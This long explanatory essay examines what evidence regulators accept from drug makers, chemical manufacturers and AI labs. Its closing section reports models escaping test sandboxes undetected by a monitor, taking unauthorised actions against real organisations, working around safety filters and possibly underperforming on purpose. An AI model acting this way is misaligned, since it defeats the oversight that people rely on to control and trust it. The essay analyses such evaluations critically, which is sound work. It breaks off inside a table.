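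In principle, this can be as strict as the two-trial rule. *Combining Evidence from Clinical Trials in Conditional or Accelerated Approval* (2021) points out that if a drug must succeed in trials both before and after approval, a useless one again has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both. But patients take the drug in the meantime, and the protection depends on the company finishing the second trial and the FDA acting on a bad result. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* examined 32 uses of drugs that won accelerated approval between 2009 and 2018. The FDA had converted 19 of them to regular approval, but not the other 13. Some of those 13 were recent, so this isn't a failure rate, but it shows how long it can remain unclear whether a drug works.

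### Fees and deadlines

In 1992, Congress also passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies agreed to pay fees when they applied for approval, and the FDA used the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency committed to deadlines, initially about twelve months for most standard applications and six for urgent ones. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry. The fees now pay most of the cost of reviewing new drugs.

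The deadlines didn't formally change what counted as evidence, but they may have changed how carefully officials could examine it. Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They found that approvals had begun to bunch in the weeks just before a deadline. Compared with drugs that the FDA approved at other times, those it approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the most serious kind of warning.

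Safety withdrawals are rare, so these estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the first ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed the data in a letter to the journal. Reviewers may also leave the hardest cases until last, in which case the drugs approved just before a deadline would have been riskier from the start. The bunching is harder to dismiss, since there is no medical reason for so many drugs to become acceptable just before a deadline.

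### How one trial became normal

In 1997, Congress renewed the user fees and, in the same law, amended the definition of substantial evidence. The old wording had "generally been interpreted" as requiring two trials, according to the FDA's notice on *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The new wording let the agency accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence" if it judged them sufficient. Congress set no minimum for confirmatory evidence, which can include animal studies, results for a related disease, or data on how the drug acts in the body.

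Single-trial approvals then became steadily more common. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020) covers 273 new drugs from three periods. Using the FDA's files, it counts the pivotal trials, those on which reviewers mainly relied, for each approved use of a drug. Among the 293 uses with complete records, the share approved on a single pivotal trial was 19% in 1995–1997, 40% in 2005–2007 and 47% in 2015–2017.

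Other counts agree fairly well. In a 2014 study of 188 drugs that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2012, Nicholas Downing and colleagues put the share at 37%. *Participation of the elderly, women, and minorities in pivotal trials* reported 41 of 92 uses for 2011–2013. By 2024, about two-thirds of new drugs approved by the FDA's main drug centre relied on one trial, according to figures from the research firm AgencyIQ in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*.

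Much of this change came from the kinds of drugs that companies were developing, rather than from a general loosening. Between the first and last of Zhang's periods, cancer's share of new uses rose from 11% to 27%, and the share of drugs in special programmes for serious diseases rose from 35% to 64%. Cancer drugs rarely have two trials. *Association between control group therapy and magnitude of clinical benefit* covers 164 approvals for solid tumours that rested on randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, and 158 of those approvals had only one such trial.

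Zhang and colleagues found that the typical pivotal trial grew from 277 patients to 467 and ran for more than twice as long, but the share of pivotal trials that used randomisation fell from 94% to 82%. Nearly all of that fall came from drugs in the special programmes. For other drugs, the share was above 95% in both the first and last periods. The FDA had kept much of its old standard for ordinary drugs while applying a different one to a growing number of exceptions.

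### Aducanumab

The FDA could interpret the exceptions broadly. In June 2021, it approved aducanumab, the first new drug for Alzheimer's disease in 18 years. The manufacturer, Biogen, had run two trials of the same design, each with more than 1,600 patients, but stopped both in March 2019 after an interim analysis predicted they would fail. When Biogen added data from the months before it stopped the trials, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% less than those on the placebo. In the other trial, the high dose had not helped.

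The FDA's staff disagreed about how to interpret the two trials. Its neurology officials, who had worked closely with Biogen on the new analysis, found the successful trial persuasive and thought they could explain the failed one. The agency's statistical reviewer thought the failed trial contradicted the successful one. In November 2020, the FDA asked a panel of outside advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

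The FDA then granted accelerated approval on a different basis. The drug cleared amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain, and the FDA judged that clearing them was reasonably likely to slow the disease. It hadn't asked the panel to vote on that theory, and officials had told the panel at its meeting that they weren't using plaque as a surrogate endpoint. Three advisers resigned. The advisers had no veto, so the FDA was within its rights, but accepting this kind of evidence meant it didn't have to resolve the contradiction between the two trials.

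Patients' advocates had also pressed for approval. The Alzheimer's Association, a charity that received some funding from Biogen and other drug companies, argued that people with a fatal disease and few treatments should be allowed to take the chance. Carpenter's theory of reputation can explain the decision if the charity had more influence, and Abraham's theory of corporate bias can explain it if Biogen did.

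Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials. Biogen abandoned it in 2024, before finishing the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so whether it works will probably remain unknown. In 2022, a large trial found that lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, modestly slowed decline. The FDA may therefore have been partly right that lower amyloid, the surrogate endpoint, predicts a benefit to patients, but it didn't have that evidence when it approved aducanumab.

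### One trial by default

In December 2025, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told STAT that the agency would normally ask for one trial (*FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*). He said the idea had come up in meetings with industry and that scientific staff supported it. Two agency sources told STAT that nobody had consulted the scientific staff on the draft announcement, and that the plan had contributed to the sudden retirement of Richard Pazdur, the FDA's top drug regulator. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that Pazdur later confirmed the plan was one of his reasons for leaving.

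Makary and Vinay Prasad, who then ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, formally announced the one-trial default in a medical journal on February 18, 2026. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) accept that a second trial cuts the false positives among useless drugs from 250 in 10,000 to about 6. They argue that this mattered more when scientists knew less biology, because companies today rarely test a drug without good reason to think it works. They give the example of imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved blood counts. The later fall in deaths was large enough to show up in national statistics.

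Imatinib is a good argument for flexibility but a weak one for making a single trial the default, because its effect was enormous and the FDA could already approve such drugs without a second trial. A second trial is most useful when a drug's benefit is small enough to be mistaken for chance. Prasad and Makary are also right that two badly designed trials prove less than one good one, but that is a reason to demand better trials regardless of how many are required.

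Their argument about cost is stronger. They estimate that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years. A company that can't afford a second trial may abandon a good drug.

Makary also told STAT that one well-designed trial can have the same statistical power as two. This holds if the trial is about twice as large and its significance threshold is 40 times stricter. The FDA has not set such a threshold. In June it issued a revised draft of its guidance to companies. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) interprets the draft to mean that a trial that misses even the usual threshold may sometimes be acceptable, for example when other evidence for the drug is strong. The draft also warns that the usual threshold may be too lenient for a drug that seemed unlikely to work before the trial.

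To replace an ordinary second trial, confirmatory evidence would therefore have to be something a useless drug produces no more than 1 time in 40. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that a company will generally need either a "highly persuasive" trial or "strong" confirmatory evidence. If the trial is highly persuasive, the draft guidance lets early-phase data serve as the confirmatory evidence. That requirement is easy to meet, because nearly every drug that reaches a pivotal trial has encouraging early data, including the many that go on to fail.

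People in the industry disagree about how much the draft changes. Rex, in the AMR.Solutions newsletter, sees nothing dramatically new in it. The draft is stricter than the 2019 version on one point. The FDA has removed a passage that treated some large trials as the equivalent of two, and now says that a company with one trial must always add confirmatory evidence. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that the number of single-trial approvals may not rise by much, but that the balance of power has shifted, because the FDA now has to tell a company that it needs a second trial, whereas before the company had to argue that one was enough.

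Grossman's point about the burden of proof matters most for ordinary drugs. Prasad and Makary defend the change partly by arguing that people tend to stick with the default. That applies to the FDA's reviewers as well as to companies. A reviewer who has doubts about a drug for diabetes or depression must now justify asking for another trial, possibly to superiors who have said in print that they want fewer. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor and one of the three advisers who resigned over aducanumab, told STAT that the agency was disempowering itself.

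Not all companies have welcomed the policy either. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA official who now works for a firm that runs trials, told BioSpace that companies want predictable rules above all. She advised companies that had agreed on two trials with the FDA to continue with both if they could afford to.

European regulators may give companies another reason to do so. The European Medicines Agency has accepted single trials since 2001, but only if the results are exceptionally compelling and statistically much stronger than the usual threshold. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* reports that in September 2026 the agency's leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position". A company that wants to sell a drug in both the US and Europe must still satisfy the stricter regulator.

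The FDA stopped taking comments on its draft on September 22 and had not announced a final version by early December. Prasad and Makary have both left the posts they held when they announced the policy. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the health secretary named Sara Brenner acting commissioner on November 30, after the White House had withdrawn a nominee for the permanent job. The 1997 law would allow her to finish the guidance, rewrite it or leave it as a draft.

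## Why do chemical regulators rely on studies paid for by manufacturers?

Chemical regulators rely on manufacturers' studies mainly because they have few others. A two-year cancer study in rats costs millions of dollars, and no government has the budget to run one on every pesticide and industrial compound. Making the seller pay also seems fairer than making taxpayers pay. In the US, pesticide manufacturers must submit information on testing and possible harms before the EPA will register a product, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Monsanto v. Durnell* (2026) explains. The danger is that a laboratory will report the results its customers want, as the largest private testing laboratory in the US was found to have done in the 1970s.

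### Industrial Bio-Test

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, in Illinois, ran more than a third of the toxicology tests that private American laboratories did. In 1976, FDA inspectors noticed inconsistent data in one of its studies. A laboratory assistant later testified that wild rats had got in with the test animals, that dead rats had rotted in their cages before anyone could examine them, and that his manager had made up body weights to fill gaps in the records.

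The manager, Paul Wright, had come from Monsanto, the laboratory's largest customer, and later returned there as toxicology manager. In 1975, the laboratory described one of Monsanto's industrial chemicals as "slightly tumorigenic" in a draft report. A Monsanto manager asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and the laboratory made the change. In 1983, a federal court in Chicago convicted Wright and two others of fraud.

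The EPA told 235 companies to re-examine more than 4,000 of the laboratory's tests, and the scandal cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides sold in the United States, according to Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*. One of those pesticides was the weedkiller Roundup. Monsanto acknowledges in *Testing fraud* (2005) that auditors found some of the original Roundup studies invalid, and says it repeated them all.

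Regulators continued to accept tests commissioned by companies, but they began to police how laboratories kept records. The FDA's rules on good laboratory practice took effect in 1979, and the EPA issued similar ones in 1983. EPA's *Good Laboratory Practice Standards* (1989) requires a laboratory to write a protocol before it starts, put one scientist in charge of the study and keep the raw data so that an inspector can retrace the work. A quality assurance unit whose members take no part in the study must check it. These rules make it much harder to fabricate data, if somebody inspects the laboratories. GAO's *Pesticide Safety* (2014), a report by Congress's audit office, concluded that the EPA's inspection programme needed improvement.

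In 1981, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, introduced test guidelines and a system of mutual acceptance of data. The guidelines describe how to run each standard study, including how many animals to use and which organs to examine. If a laboratory in one member country follows them and good laboratory practice, regulators in the others must accept the study for their own assessments. They may interpret the results differently, but they can't make the company repeat the test. This saves a lot of money and many animals. Companies also know in advance which studies regulators will accept, while a university scientist who designs a new test has no such assurance.

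Good laboratory practice doesn't cover whether a test can detect the harm in question. A laboratory could keep perfect records while looking for the wrong effect in an animal that barely responds to the chemical. The guidelines are supposed to prevent this, but governments have to agree on each revision, which can take years.

### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A, or BPA, is used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans, and it mimics the hormone oestrogen. To set a safe dose, regulators usually find the highest dose that does animals no apparent harm and divide it by a safety factor. A 2002 rat study by Rochelle Tyl and colleagues was critical to Europe's choice of that no-harm dose, according to *Qualichem In Vivo*, an analysis of how experts judge such studies. In 2006, the European Food Safety Authority divided a no-harm dose of 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day by 100 to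 set a limit of 50 micrograms.

This method assumes that a chemical does less harm at lower doses. Hormones may not fit this assumption. *The Toxic Origins of Disease* explains that low hormone concentrations normally stimulate the body's receptors, while high ones can shut the same pathways down. If BPA acts this way, a study that finds no effect at high doses can miss one at the doses people get from food.

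In 2005, the biologists Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes counted the published animal studies of low doses of bisphenol A. Of the 104 with government funding, 94 reported significant effects, while none of the 11 funded by industry did. In *Bisphenol A*, vom Saal and Hughes (2006) said they were responding to a review, paid for by the American Plastics Council, that had covered only 19 studies and found the evidence for low-dose effects very weak. According to *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices* (vom Saal and Myers, 2010), more than 200 government-funded studies had reported such effects by 2010, and still no industry-funded study had.

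The weedkiller atrazine is another case. *Credibility of Scientists* (Sass, 2006) describes a comparison of studies on whether atrazine damages genes. The studies companies had submitted to the EPA were all negative, unlike more than a dozen published ones.

Chance can't explain the gap between 94 out of 104 and none out of 11, but the two groups of studies differed in more than funding. The industry studies mostly used standard methods on large numbers of animals. Academics tended to look for subtler changes in smaller groups, and they find it easier to publish a paper that reports an effect than one that doesn't. The count shows that a study's sponsor predicts its result, but it doesn't show that industry laboratories cheated. A company can run a test honestly and still get the answer it wants by choosing one that is unlikely to find a problem.

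Myers and colleagues argued that American and European regulators had declared BPA safe mainly on the strength of a few industry studies that followed good laboratory practice, and had set aside hundreds of academic studies that didn't. Much of the argument concerns positive controls, which are animals given a substance known to cause the effect researchers are looking for. If those animals don't respond, the experiment has failed. In two of the industry studies, a potent synthetic oestrogen had no effect, and an American government panel rejected both as unusable.

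The mice in a later study by Tyl's group did respond to natural oestrogen, but only at roughly 100 to 200 micrograms per kilogram per day. In many tests, BPA is about 1,000 times weaker than that hormone. Myers and colleagues concluded that the study couldn't be expected to detect BPA's effects below 10 to 100 milligrams per kilogram per day, which is at least 200 times the European limit. They also noted that the untreated mice's prostates weighed more than 70 milligrams, compared with about 40 in other laboratories, and suspected that the dissectors had included other tissue.

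Tyl, whose BPA research the chemical industry had funded, replied in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (Tyl, 2009). She defended using guideline studies to assess risk and described how scientists validate new measurements before adding them to the guidelines. Two years later, a group of toxicologists made a similar case in *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards*. They called it naive to attribute the conflicting results to funding. University studies and guideline studies have different purposes, they argued, and university scientists want to discover mechanisms and often have to use few animals.

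Both sides had found a real weakness in the other's evidence. A small study that measures many things will often find a difference by chance, and a large study will still miss real harm if its test is insensitive. By preferring guideline studies, regulators accepted a greater risk of missing harm, and it isn't clear that they meant to.

In 2012, American government agencies tried to settle the matter with a joint experiment called CLARITY-BPA. *Consortium-Based Science* (Birnbaum, Bucher and colleagues, 2012) describes the collaborative approach behind it. FDA scientists ran a guideline study on rats at five doses, following good laboratory practice. They also sent animals and tissue from the same experiment to 14 academic groups, who applied their own methods and had to submit their data before learning which rats had received BPA.

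The design was excellent, but the two sides still disagreed about the results. In 2018, the FDA's scientists reported minimal effects, and the agency reaffirmed that BPA was safe in its authorised uses. In one part of the guideline study, rats on the lowest dose had developed more mammary tumours than untreated rats. Rats on higher doses had not, so the FDA's scientists doubted that BPA was responsible. Several of the academics thought BPA acted like a hormone and expected low doses to have effects that higher ones did not, so they counted the tumours as evidence of harm. They also reported other effects at the lowest dose. The experiment had removed most of the differences between the two kinds of study, but the dispute continued because the two sides made different assumptions about dose.

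In 2023, the European Food Safety Authority reviewed a wider set of studies, including academic ones, and cut its limit for BPA to 0.2 nanograms, 250,000 times lower than its 2006 limit. The key evidence was an effect on immune cells in mice. Germany's risk assessment institute and the European Medicines Agency formally disagreed with the new limit, but in December 2024 the European Commission banned BPA from most materials that touch food.

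### When nobody has the data

Most industrial chemicals have few studies, unlike BPA, which had hundreds, and for those chemicals the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. The US put much of that burden on the government in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 and moved some of it to companies in 2016. The European Union had already shifted more of the burden to companies in 2006 with REACH, its law on the registration and authorisation of chemicals.

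| | A new chemical that nobody has tested | A chemical already on sale |
|---|---|---|
| **US law of 1976** | The company may sell it after 90 days unless the EPA acts | The EPA must show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy |
| **US reform of 2016** | The EPA must reach a decision first, and must restrict the chemical if it has too little information | The EPA must still show an unreasonable risk, but may choose a stricter remedy |
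| **EU's REACH** | The company may not sell a tonne or more a year without submitting data | The company must submit data to keep selling it, and must justify uses of the most hazardous chemicals; authorities must show an unacceptable risk to restrict others |

Under the 1976 law, the EPA generally had to show that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk before it could order a company to test it, which is hard to do without tests. This put a company with no data in a stronger position than one that had tested its chemicals. In 2005, Congress's audit office reported that only about 15% of the notices companies filed for new chemicals contained any health or safety test data.

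The EPA also struggled to act on chemicals it knew were dangerous. It spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which causes cancer, and compiled a 45,000-page record. In 1991, an appeals court threw out most of the ban because the agency hadn't shown that it was the least burdensome option. The EPA didn't ban another chemical under that part of the law for the next 25 years. The 2016 reform removed that requirement and let the agency order tests without first showing a possible risk. In March 2024, the EPA used its new powers to ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported.

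REACH, the EU's chemicals law, makes companies responsible for proving that their chemicals are safe, which has made the EU more dependent on the evidence they produce. Its principle is "no data, no market", and companies that sell more of a chemical must submit more data. They must also follow good laboratory practice in new safety tests on animals. But a company can meet its burden of proof with a poor file if nobody checks it. REACH originally required the European Chemicals Agency to check only 5% of the files for compliance, and the European Commission later raised this to 20%.

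### Who gains from a stricter standard

A demand for better evidence helps whichever side wins when the evidence falls short. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the limit for benzene from ten parts per million of air to one. Benzene, a component of petrol, causes leukaemia. OSHA had good evidence of this at high exposures but little at ten parts per million. Its policy was to treat no amount of a carcinogen as safe and to set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet.

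The American Petroleum Institute sued, and the Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. The lead opinion, which four of the nine justices supported, held that OSHA must first show that the existing limit more likely than not left workers at significant risk. As a rough guide, a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. The opinion allowed OSHA to err on the side of caution if reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

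OSHA estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths for every 1,000 workers, and it reinstated the stricter limit in 1987. The estimate met the Court's test, although it depended on the kind of choice between curves that Wagner calls a science charade. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan later estimated that the nine-year delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths. The Court was right that an agency should have some idea of the size of a risk before it imposes large costs, but the wait for this estimate harmed workers rather than the companies that had asked for it.

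Rules about access to data can have the same effect. In 1996, a lawyer advised the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds to campaign for public access to the data behind the EPA's decisions, and to talk about procedure rather than second-hand smoke. In January 2021, two weeks before President Trump's first term ended, the EPA issued such a rule, which would have given less weight to important dose-response studies if outsiders couldn't get the underlying data and check the results.

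The industry's unpublished studies would benefit from more independent checking. But some of the best evidence on air pollution comes from the medical records of people whom researchers promised confidentiality. The EPA's rule would have counted that promise against the research, however sound the results. Within weeks, a federal judge in Montana vacated the rule at the new administration's request, because the EPA had issued it under a legal power that covered only its internal procedures.

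President Trump returned to the subject in May 2025 with an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which lists nine qualities that government science should have, including reproducibility, transparency and unbiased peer review. Few scientists would object to the list, but thousands signed an open letter against the order, partly because of how agencies are to enforce it. The head of each agency picks a senior appointee to oversee complaints that staff have broken the rules. Hardly any study fully meets all nine standards, so a political official can nearly always find a reason to reject a study that is inconvenient.

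The phrase has since entered the EPA's routine work. In August 2026, the agency published a list of studies on glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, and invited the public to suggest others. Because it relies on "gold-standard science", the agency asked people to send each study's underlying data or explain how to get them (EPA, 2026). It didn't say that it would ignore studies without data, but companies can comply more easily than others because good laboratory practice already obliges them to keep their data.

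### The glyphosate review

In 2000, the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of the evidence on Roundup by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of whom worked for Monsanto. It concluded that the weedkiller posed no health risk to people, and it became one of the most cited papers on glyphosate. In 2017, a lawsuit made internal Monsanto emails public. In one, an employee proposed saving money on a new paper by having the company write it and outside scientists "just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way.

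The paper remained unretracted for eight years after Monsanto's ghostwriting was revealed in court. The journal's editor, Martin van den Berg, said that nobody had complained to him until July 2025, when Alexander Kaurov and the historian Naomi Oreskes asked for a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). His retraction notice appeared online that November, and Law360's *Journal Editor Retracts Article On Safety Of Roundup Due To ‘Critical Issues’* (2025) dates the formal retraction to December 5.

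Van den Berg's main reason was that Monsanto employees had apparently helped to write the paper without being named as authors. He also objected that its conclusions on cancer relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies when other studies existed. U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems* reports that he also said the authors may have received undisclosed payments from Monsanto. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that the acknowledgements had thanked Monsanto's scientists for their contributions.

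More than 60 toxicologists and other researchers want the paper reinstated. In July 2026, *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues) argued that the editor had found no fraud or scientific error, and that expert panels with access to all the data had since reached similar conclusions. The second point is a good one, and the retraction doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer. But people relied on the review partly because its authors seemed independent, and they would have given it less weight if they had known that Monsanto helped write it.

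Scientists still disagree about whether glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic in 2015, while the EPA considers it unlikely to cause cancer in people. *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* (Henderson, 2026) reports that a committee of the European Chemicals Agency again decided against classifying it as a carcinogen in September 2026. Two months later, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released three analyses linking it to cancer. The Center for Biological Diversity welcomed them in *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026). A blog post, *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026), objects that the analyses contain no new data and show little sign of a link.

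The dispute over authorship has spread to papers that may matter more to regulators. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis is investigating two reviews, from 2013 and 2015, that also found glyphosate safe. Authors on both reviews stand by them, and one author of the 2013 review denies that it was ghostwritten. The lead author of the 2015 review and the current editor of the journal that published both have signed the call to reinstate the retracted paper.

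According to an investigation by the magazine *Mother Jones*, an internal memo shows that the EPA had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote the 2013 paper, but the agency kept relying on it without telling the public (summarised in SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”*, 2026). If so, good laboratory practice did not help, because it governs how laboratories run experiments, not who writes the reviews that interpret them.

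The public learned about Monsanto's emails through lawsuits by people who believed Roundup had given them cancer. On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that such people can't sue under state law over a missing cancer warning if the EPA approved the label without one, as Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. The ruling gives the EPA's reading of the evidence more legal force and will probably lead to fewer of the lawsuits that reveal how companies produced that evidence.

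## What evidence do AI labs offer that a model is safe, and what can it show?

AI labs largely choose their own safety tests, whereas pesticide makers run standard tests that governments have agreed on. The labs' system cards and risk reports include capability evaluations, trials with human users, expert ratings, attempts to break safeguards and observations of how the model behaves. A lab may then combine these results into a safety case. Applying any of these results outside the test requires an assumption, which can be false even if the lab reports the result accurately.

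### Tests of dangerous capabilities

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a capability evaluation should work. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design simpler tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, try to get the model to do them, and restrict the model if it succeeds. If the model fails, the lab infers that it can't do the dangerous tasks either. This inference assumes that the evaluators thought of every relevant harm, that no model could do the dangerous task while failing the stand-in, and that the evaluators got the model's best performance.

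One proxy for a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on it, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. If the model had scored well below the experts, Anthropic could have argued that it knew too little to help anyone make a weapon. Because it scored above them, the company relies on safeguards instead. The high score does not prove that the model would be much help in a laboratory, since answering questions is easier than growing a virus.

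Small differences in such scores mean little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the virology test, the ranking of two older models reversed, as Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic also plans to drop its test of evading DNA screening, because the automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept others that wouldn't.

### Why it is hard to prove that a model can't do something

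A test can show that a model is able to do a task, but not that it is unable to, because evaluators try only certain prompts and tools for a limited time. Someone else may later get the model to succeed by giving it better instructions, connecting it to specialised software or training it further. Evaluators can also mistake a refusal for an inability. To avoid this, Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, but even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

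Barnett and Thiergart think a lab may be able to justify its assumption about best performance when the worry is misuse, because its evaluators can remove a model's safety training and retrain it for a task, while the public gets only monitored access. That advantage would disappear if somebody stole the model. They currently see no way to justify the assumption when the worry is a model acting on its own, because evaluators would then need to find the true limit of the model's abilities, and the model might deliberately underperform.

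A lab can build in a margin for future discoveries. In a sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues assume a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, plus some further training, and require a new safety case once actual improvements exceed that. This is sensible, but the lab has to forecast how large the margin should be, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that forecasters of AI capabilities have no track record to rely on.

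### Trials with people, and expert ratings

To measure directly whether a model helps people, a lab could randomly assign novices to do a task with either the model and the internet or the internet alone, then compare their work. If both groups did equally well, the lab would infer that real attackers would gain little from the model. This assumes that the volunteers resemble attackers in skill, patience and motivation. It also assumes that the task resembles making a weapon, even though no lab can let volunteers finish making one.

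In one of Anthropic's exercises for Mythos 5.1, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise.

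That conclusion may be right, but the exercise had little chance of showing it was wrong. Even if the specialists had taken first and second place, that would happen by chance 1 time in 10. None of the biologists was a novice. All five teams used the model, so the exercise couldn't measure how much it helped. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without it, which is informative but still an opinion.

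Anthropic also asks specialists in biological and chemical defence to rate the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). If nobody gives a 4, the company can argue that the model doesn't yet replace the scarce experts who matter for its CB-2 threshold. The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

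This argument holds only if the experts would recognise a rare insight and used the model well. The split among the chemists makes the second condition doubtful. The model's plans tended to be over-optimistic, some with figures wrong by a factor of ten or more, and people who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors. The highest rating probably matters more than the median, since an attacker needs only one successful collaboration.

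### Attempts to break the safeguards

Once a lab accepts that a model may be dangerous, its safety claim depends on the model's safeguards. Testers look for jailbreaks, ways to get a model to break its safety rules. If skilled testers fail, the lab infers that real attackers will rarely succeed. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, but the strength of such a finding depends on how well testers searched.

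The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its testers take to find a jailbreak that works generally. In December 2025, the British government announced that this now took several hours, compared with minutes for the previous generation of models (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. The increase is an improvement, but it measures only the time needed to find the first jailbreak, and an attacker who finds one can share it with others.

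Labs also need safeguards against the model itself, such as a second AI system that monitors its actions. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering the monitor's alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If it tried in all the others, about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape (0.36 × 0.45).

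Both figures are correct, but the 16% is more relevant if one expects the model to keep refusing, and the 45% is more relevant for judging the monitor. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so neither figure is a forecast for the released product. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

### Observations of the model's conduct

Labs also watch what models do when nobody is trying to misuse them. If a model behaves well in tests and in monitored work, the lab infers that it will behave well elsewhere. This inference assumes that the monitors catch misconduct and that the model behaves the same way when it isn't monitored.

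Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the older Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI hacking exercise. The testers had switched on internet access and turned off the safeguards against hacking. The situations differed as well as the models, since most ordinary work gives a model little reason or opportunity to attack anyone.

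The choice of denominator can change a failure rate enormously. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access and found three break-ins to real outside systems, or 1 in 47,000. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is a rate of about 1 in 120 million, but many of the extra transcripts came from tasks unrelated to hacking.

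### What 1,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a lab runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures. If each use of the model fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1,000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.003. At any higher failure rate, that chance would be below 5%, so the lab can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. When no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately this bound.

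A failure rate of 0.3% would produce about 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests can't show that.

| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 tests show no failure | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
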